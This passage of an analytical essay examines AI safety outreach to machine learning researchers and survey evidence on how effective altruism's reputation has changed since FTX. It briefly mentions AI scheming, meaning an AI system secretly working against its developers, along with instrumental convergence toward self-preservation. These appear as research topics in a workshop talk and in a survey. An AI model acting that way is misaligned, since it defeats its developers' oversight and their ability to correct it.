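On calls with people who hadn't sought it out, Arkose often stressed that AI safety was a legitimate field whose researchers could publish at leading conferences and get funding. With professors, it discussed grants they could apply for. This approach addresses the career worries Hobbhahn had found, but it could also encourage the relabeling he had warned about, since a professor can look for overlap with AI safety to get a grant without being persuaded that the risk is serious.

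Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. It had sought at least $200,000, which with its reserves would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders said it was close to their standard, but it received little explanation. Arkose guessed that they might have feared a bad call would put a senior researcher off AI safety. Its closure isn't evidence that the calls failed. Kairos, which recruits students, announced its $50 million the next year, which shows how differently funders could treat recruiters of students and recruiters of senior researchers.

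### Researchers invite their peers

The Alignment Workshops came closer to the original idea of ML-native outreach. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities organized the first one, held in San Francisco in February 2023, for 80 people whom *Alignment Workshop Talks* describes as leading ML researchers. Jacob Steinhardt spoke, and so did Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, whose work had done less well in the survey.

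Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, told the audience in *Opening Remarks* (2023) that the organizers wanted mainstream ML researchers to encounter ideas about alignment, and hoped to help make AGI safety a mainstream subject in ML. He thought decades of slow progress had taught ML researchers to expect little, so they dismissed people who asked what would happen if AI became extremely capable.

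Sutskever then built his argument from methods that everyone in the room knew. People have a good idea of what a model is learning when they train it to imitate examples they have labeled themselves, such as transcribed speech, but much less idea when they train it on huge amounts of internet text. A model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, can find strategies that no person would have thought of, as AlphaZero did in board games. He asked what would happen when such a system pursued goals in the real world, or wrote programs too long for anyone to check.

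The talk was technical but not cautious. Sutskever said AGI was extremely likely within the audience's lifetime and called its impact "mega gigantic". But listeners could challenge each step, and the organizers published recordings that include many interruptions and debates. Few first-year students at an introductory fellowship could have argued with him on equal terms.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, runs the series. At the New Orleans workshop in December 2023, its co-founder Adam Gleave described a weakness his colleagues had found in a Go program that usually beats the best human players. In *AGI Safety*, Gleave (2023) used the example to argue that even very capable systems can fail in ways their makers don't notice. He asked the audience to take the lead on technical standards for safe AI. He also said FAR.AI was hiring and invited them to refer people from their "amazing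 networks".

Later workshops were larger. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 researchers, and a London workshop in March 2026 drew more than 200. On July 6, 2026, nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organizations met in Seoul alongside ICML, a leading ML conference. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), speakers mostly asked for better research. Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI, for example, urged the audience to develop ways to measure whether safety work was keeping up with AI's capabilities. The organizers invited people to register interest in future events but did not require a six-month career plan like the one a BlueDot course requires.

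These attendance figures don't show how many skeptics the workshops persuaded. The first workshop was explicitly for researchers who hadn't encountered alignment, but by 2026 much of the audience already worked on it. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is a newcomer's account of the London event. The newcomer had to describe their interest in alignment, their goals for the event and the people they hoped to meet. They had come through a Cambridge fellowship that accepts fewer than 1 percent of applicants, and only about 15 percent of the fellows who applied to the workshop got in. They found everyone friendly and thought this was partly because the selection led people to trust each other.

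The author had three or four scheduled meetings a day and asked many people the same technical question about how to study the inside of a model. Some researchers asked what the author was trying to find out, which was more useful than a direct answer. One gave feedback as if reviewing a paper. The schedule was intense, like that of the events that won over the Columbia president, but these conversations were about a research question on which people openly differed.

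Speakers also disagreed in public. At the London workshop, Hobbhahn, by then at Apollo Research, called for more systematic study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists a talk by Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, who argued that current research on scheming might be misleading because of circular methods. An introductory course would benefit from assigning both talks.

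### Famous researchers and junior ones

The best-known machine learning researchers to warn about AI risk are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 both signed a short public statement comparing the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, according to FAR.AI's *News* page, they joined other scientists in calling for limits on dangerous AI development and for emergency preparations. These warnings made it much harder to dismiss concern about AI as limited to EA.

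For a student with no technical training, the opinion of two such experts is evidence. But a recruiter who mentions them should also mention Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and has publicly rejected fears of this kind. An ML researcher can assess the technical work directly instead of relying on awards. At the San Diego workshop, Bengio presented a plan for AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. His colleagues could check that plan for mistakes, but they would find little to check in a signature on a statement.

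Outreach by other machine learning researchers probably puts less pressure on an established researcher than student recruiting puts on a freshman. The researcher can check the technical claims, is used to arguing with colleagues, and keeps her job and friends if she isn't convinced. Even the less established people Hobbhahn met were mostly doctoral students like him, so they had little reason to fear disagreeing with him.

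The situation is different for people who depend on the messenger. Suppose Ines, the computer science student, has begun a doctorate, and her supervisor returns from an Alignment Workshop convinced that his whole lab should work on AI safety. He explains the arguments carefully, never mentions a deadline and sincerely invites objections. But he will write her letters of recommendation and may help decide whether she gets funding next year. She could find it harder to tell him he is wrong than to leave an EA club.

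Money can add to this. The San Diego workshop included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research, and Coefficient Giving funds both FAR.AI and much of the student recruiting. Researchers need to know where grants are available. But when the person explaining a risk can also help a listener get a grant or a job, the listener has a reason to agree that doesn't depend on the argument.

FAR.AI's confidentiality rule for the Seoul workshop may have helped people speak freely. According to the event page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, conversations were off the record unless a participant agreed otherwise, so a junior researcher could express doubts without seeing them in the press. But the rule can't stop a senior colleague who hears those doubts from holding them against her when later reviewing her job application.

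Supervisors and workshop organizers could reduce this pressure by keeping discussions of AI risk separate from decisions about jobs and grants. A supervisor could tell Ines that her current project is safe whatever she concludes, and ask someone outside the lab to hear her objections. Anonymous questions at workshops would help too, especially if speakers had to answer the most critical ones.

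## Has the reputation of effective altruism and AI safety recovered?

In 2026, Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote that public perception of EA "seems to have at least stabilized". They relied on surveys that began in July 2024, more than two years after Hawking's post and almost two years after FTX collapsed. Such surveys can show whether opinion is still getting worse, but showing that it has recovered would require a comparable measurement from before the trouble started.

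The answer also depends on whose opinion matters. Most Americans have never heard of EA, but students at selective universities may see it recruiting every autumn. ML researchers often have views about whether AI could cause human extinction, but not necessarily about the people who warn of it. Former members know EA best, but they are the hardest group to survey.

### The public

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that has long surveyed the EA community, also polls the American public about EA in a series called Pulse. The first wave, in the summer of 2024, had 4,890 respondents, and the second, from February to April 2025, had about 5,600. CEA still cited the second wave in its 2026 progress report.

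Researchers have difficulty identifying who knows what EA is, because its name consists of two ordinary words. About 12 percent of adults said they had heard of it, but 8 percent also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people to explain EA in their own words, and only 1 to 2 percent gave an answer suggesting they had come across it. Fewer than 1 percent passed a stricter test that required a clear reference to one of EA's main ideas or to a person or scandal connected with it.

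Elsey and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, found that 65 to 70 percent of the people who knew EA viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. Only one to two percent of the 5,600 respondents knew EA, so these percentages come from 56 to 112 people. If 80 people knew EA and 67 percent of them liked it, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and the true figure could be anywhere from 57 to 77 percent. Two waves with 80 such people each would have to differ by about 15 points before anyone could be reasonably confident that opinion had changed.

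In the first wave, 39 people passed the strict test and another 34 passed only the looser one, according to the researchers' replies under *Pulse 2024*. In the strict group, 51 percent were positive and 38 percent, or about 15 people, were negative. Nine people mentioned FTX in their explanation, and all nine disliked EA. Without them, the negative share of the strict group would have been about 20 percent. They belong in the count, but a survey that depends this much on nine people can't detect modest changes in opinion.

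Positive views in the strict group rose from 51 percent in 2024 to at least 65 percent in 2025, but Elsey and Moss found no reliable change when they tested for one. If the second group was about as small as the first, chance could easily account for a difference of 14 points.

Many more respondents hadn't heard of EA, so the estimates for this group are more precise. The researchers showed them a short description of EA as using reason and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, with comparing charities as an example. The share who responded positively fell from 64 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, mostly because more people were neutral. Only 7 percent were negative in 2025. But the description didn't mention retreats, career advice or FTX, so these answers measure how attractive EA sounds to a stranger, which is useful to a recruiter, and not EA's reputation.

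Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reported a survey of 6,130 American adults from April 2022, before FTX collapsed and a month before Hawking's post. Further polls up to October 2023 found no dramatic rise in awareness of EA, according to a post read aloud on The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of EA writing. The collapse did make FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, famous, and by 2024 about one in five adults claimed to know of him.

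The general public therefore seems not to have formed much of an opinion of EA, which limits the damage a scandal can do, as one of the Pulse researchers pointed out. But student groups don't recruit from the general public, and one well-informed roommate may influence a freshman more than the public does.

### Students at selective universities

Awareness is higher at the universities where EA has recruited most. Elsey and Moss found that people who had attended any of 25 selective institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the 20 highest-ranked American universities, were more likely to know of EA than other people who had been to university. *Pulse 2024* also mentions research at elite American universities suggesting that, on average, more than 10 percent of students there might know what EA is.

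The most detailed figures come from a survey of 938 New York University students, conducted before FTX collapsed. About 69 of them, or 7.4 percent, could explain EA. The researchers classed students as especially sympathetic if they agreed with a short introduction to EA, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two psychological scales. This group made up 8.8 percent of the whole sample and 17.6 percent, or about 12, of the students who already knew EA. Students who knew EA were about twice as likely to be sympathetic, but those who already shared its values were probably more likely to have noticed it.

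The researchers thought outreach might have put some students off before they found out what EA was, but said their survey wasn't designed to answer that question. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey at New York University since the reforms, so it can't show whether students' views have changed.

Rethink Priorities later did unpublished research on elite students, and one of its researchers said that only a small number of those who knew EA mentioned FTX. This is mildly encouraging for EA groups, since it suggests that most of these students don't think of the scandal first. But students who don't mention FTX may still call an EA group a cult, as students at the Cambridge freshers' fair did years before FTX existed.

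In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll that July, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same statement to 273 Harvard students in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

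The 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the Harvard figure is about 6 points. But the two groups differed in age, education and when they answered, so the gap doesn't establish that students had become more skeptical, or that campus recruiting had made them so. Harvard's AI safety group had been recruiting on a large scale since 2022, and most of the students surveyed still didn't accept its central concern. The survey question also didn't ask what students thought of the group, and they could find it pushy while agreeing with the statement or enjoy its dinners while disagreeing.

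### Machine learning researchers

Researchers have been surveyed much more about AI risk than about the people who warn of it. In the most relevant survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 graduate students, academics, engineers and safety researchers to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings are below.

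| Statement | Agreed overall | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

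The last statement is the closest measure of AI safety's reputation, and the result is good for the field. Few respondents thought safety work was a waste of time, and people in industry were the least likely to think so, but the industry and safety groups were small, so the differences between their averages may not mean much.

In the first two results, 77 percent think researchers should be concerned and 43 percent think the risks are overstated, so at least 20 percent must believe both. That is reasonable, since someone can think that a serious risk deserves attention and that its best-known advocates exaggerate it. A recruiter who hears only that researchers should be concerned will overestimate how welcome he is.

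Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. People with strong views on AI safety, for or against, may also have been more willing to respond. Field ran only one survey, so there are no earlier results for comparison.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21 percent of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field concluded that advocates should explain such concepts more clearly. That could help, but the unfamiliarity may be a result of low concern rather than its cause, because people who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. In the same survey, safety researchers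 knew somewhat less than others about some standard ML concepts, which may weaken their credibility with ML researchers.

Other surveys can make researchers seem very worried about AI or hardly worried, depending on the question. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction, and the list of risks included environmental harm and unemployment.

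Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* instead reports what researchers said worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, which didn't make the top ten. The main coder, who read thousands of the answers, found researchers' concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction would suggest. These results are compatible with Field's. An engineer who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but is certain that it is already spreading misinformation, could agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still name misinformation as her main worry.

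The researchers rated risks, concepts and the value of safety work, but they weren't asked about recruiting, including whether anyone had tried to interest them in AI safety and what they had thought of that person. Arkose asked about its own calls, but only asked people who had accepted one.

A dispute over another survey gives an idea of how some researchers see the advocates. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of researchers about the future of AI, and about 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suggested that the group's EA funding may have influenced how it worded the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one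 survey should ask. She has a point, but some of the people AI Impacts wants to inform evidently distrust a result because of who paid for it, and a better explanation of instrumental convergence wouldn't change their distrust.

### People who stopped using the name

The EA community has measured its own opinions more carefully than those of outsiders. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, surveyed 398 people between December 2023 and January 2024. Average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed. Thirty-nine percent had become less engaged over the previous year, and 29 percent more engaged.

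The most common change in behavior was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which 31 percent said they had done. Fifteen percent said they had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and only 6 percent had stopped permanently. Most of these people still believed in the ideas but thought the name was a liability, at least temporarily.

In a discussion of the survey evidence, someone at EA Netherlands said that friendly organizations had explicitly declined to associate with the group in public because of its EA branding. The commenter wouldn't name them, but thought the problem was worst in the United States and among people who spend a lot of time online. The commenter also warned against concluding from favorable polls of students and the public that EA had no reputational problem. This is only one report, but polls would miss this kind of problem. If a large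 foundation or a government department avoids EA, the results of a survey of 5,600 adults will barely change, but a local group could lose speakers, partners and funding.

Later figures are steadier. Satisfaction averaged 7.11 in the 2024 EA Survey, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020, a small decline that may be due to chance. People who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25. On a scale of how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement, 53 percent of respondents placed themselves above the midpoint, which is not very high for a movement that depends on members inviting their friends.

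The earlier survey also gives a reason to be careful with people's memories of a recovery. Some respondents had rated their satisfaction in late 2022 and, a year later, tried to recall how satisfied they had been. The ratings they recalled averaged 6.9, but those they gave at the time had averaged 7.4. Moss and his colleagues suggest that these people may have been thinking of a low point some weeks after the collapse, when more details had come out. If they misremembered, some of them believed their opinion of the community had improved when it had got worse.

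Besceli argues that many experienced members now describe themselves as "EA-adjacent" partly because the community no longer reflects their values. One commenter on his post had tried to live by EA's principles for about 14 years but had little interest in what was left of its institutions. Another, Buck, said he avoided the EA Forum because he found it corrosive, not because he disliked EA. Arden Koehler thought EA had been through a "fallow period" after FTX but was back. In her experience, longtime members still do the work and discuss it with each other, but not at local groups or on the forum.

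These people still care enough about EA to argue about it in public or fill in its surveys. Hawking's friends probably don't, so even a perfect satisfaction score in those surveys wouldn't show that EA had repaired its reputation with the people its recruiters put off.

### Other reasons for opinions to change

FTX collapsed six months after Hawking's post, while supporting organizations were starting to revise their advice, so the effects of the collapse and the reforms on opinion are hard to separate. In the second Pulse survey, people who knew both EA and FTX rated EA about 4.4 on average, compared with about 5.6 among people who knew only EA. According to the researchers, most of those who disliked EA had heard of FTX, though some may have heard of EA only because of FTX.

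A reputation can therefore improve as people forget. Between the two waves, the share of Americans who said they had heard of FTX fell from 19 to 16 percent. If the share of people familiar with EA who have also heard of FTX fell from 60 to 40 percent as younger people learned about EA, the average based on the ratings above would rise from 4.88 to 5.12, even if nobody changed their mind and no group changed how it recruited. Zach and Oscar acknowledge that time may have affected public opinion more than CEA's efforts have.

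A second crisis came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and then had to take him back within days. Press reports connected some of the directors with EA. Moss and his colleagues ran their community survey only weeks later. Of the respondents who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 4 percent named OpenAI as a very important one, compared with 13 percent for FTX. More people named EA's leadership (20 percent) or how it chooses its causes (22 percent). Sixteen percent named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism, a complaint much closer to what critics of student recruiting had said. FTX was evidently a serious problem for members, but most of their complaints would have remained without it.

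Politics may matter too. The person from EA Netherlands saw hostility both from the online left and from "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Among Pulse respondents new to EA, the share who liked the description fell between 2024 and 2025, from 73 to 67 percent of Democrats and from 59 to 50 percent of Republicans. A presidential election took place between the two waves, and in early 2025 the new administration was cutting foreign aid. Since the description mentions global poverty, some respondents may have been reacting to the cuts, but positive views fell in nearly every group and respondents weren't asked why.

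AI's progress is probably the strongest rival explanation for any change in attitudes to AI safety. In 2022, Hobbhahn had to ask colleagues to imagine a much more powerful successor to GPT-3. People can now use one, and they have read about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. A professor who dismissed AI safety in 2022 and takes it seriously now may have changed her mind because of this evidence. She may think the recruiters were right about AI and still remember them as pushy.

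Progress in AI can also hurt the field's reputation. People who were told that a catastrophe was imminent may lose patience if it doesn't arrive, and those who dislike AI companies may distrust a movement that sends so many of its members to work for them. Researchers could separate these effects from those of recruiting by comparing campuses where groups changed their recruiting methods at different times. News about AI reaches every campus, so if opinions improved only where the methods had changed, the reforms would be a more likely cause than the news.

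### Brand or trust?

In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA attributed part of the problem to poor communication. It wrote that by failing to defend itself, the community had "let critics define us and lost ground in public discourse". CEA thought public opinion could still change because few people knew about EA. It planned to tell EA's story more often, with messages that were "honest and positive". Success would include better public understanding, more favorable media coverage and more people willing to associate with EA.

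CEA's communications team, which was supposed to repair EA's reputation, began 2025 with one full-time employee, aimed for seven and ended the year with three. CEA struggled to hire because EA's damaged reputation made some candidates nervous about joining. The team relaunched EA's main website, increased its social media following by 15 percent and ran a campaign of personal stories. Zach and Oscar reported that the work aimed at people outside EA had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes". They thought morale inside the community was much higher, partly because more people wanted to work with CEA on communications than it could handle.

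Besceli thinks CEA misunderstood the problem. He argues that FTX "also happened within EA" because EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so people who had relied on those leaders' judgment had good reason to trust it less. Better publicity may repair a damaged brand, but if people's distrust is partly justified, the community has to become more trustworthy. For Besceli, that means improving its governance, transparency, accountability and members' reasoning. He also objects to the aim of being both honest and positive, and asks what CEA would do with true and relevant facts that aren't positive. He doesn't want to belong to a community that tries to cultivate his impressions of it.

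The community survey partly supports Besceli. Forty-six percent of respondents wanted EA to change more than it already had in response to FTX, and 26 percent disagreed. Most respondents still trusted CEA, but less than a year earlier, and clearly less than they trusted Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours. The survey ended in January 2024, before CEA's current chief executive started and more than a year before the strategy appeared, so it can't show whether the strategy has helped.

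In its strategy, CEA describes building trust with the community as an essential part of its role. Besceli praises a post in which CEA reflected on the lessons of Effective Ventures, its parent charity. CEA was also planning to become independent of that charity, though this has taken longer than it expected. In her reply to Besceli, McCurdy said she would discuss only growth, which she leads, and left the brand to others.

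Other people were more willing to defend the strategy. Shelby McIntyre, who worked at CEA for eight months, said that the staff had gone through a crisis of confidence after FTX, which she took as a sign that they cared about doing the right thing. She thought people at some point had to accept that there had been one bad actor and get back to work. Tristan Katz wanted more accountability from EA's leaders but did not object to a more positive message. Félix Dorn, a communications professional, saw no point in giving newcomers a full account of EA's faults, because at first they only want to know whether EA can help them do good.

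Most organizations introduce themselves by what they do well, and Dorn is right that a student who has just stopped at a recruiting table doesn't need a history of FTX. But EA groups go on to ask some students to change their careers on the advice of people they have just met. Those students need to know how far to trust that advice, so it is relevant that EA's leaders once badly misjudged one of their main donors. If organizers leave this out because it isn't positive, they are giving students one-sided information, even if everything they say is true.

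The difference between the two approaches may soon become more visible. In early 2026, CEA was preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX that it expected later in the year. Students who watch it will have questions for their local organizer. A prepared statement about one bad actor would protect the brand, but students would have more reason to trust an organizer who can explain what EA's leaders got wrong and what they have changed since.
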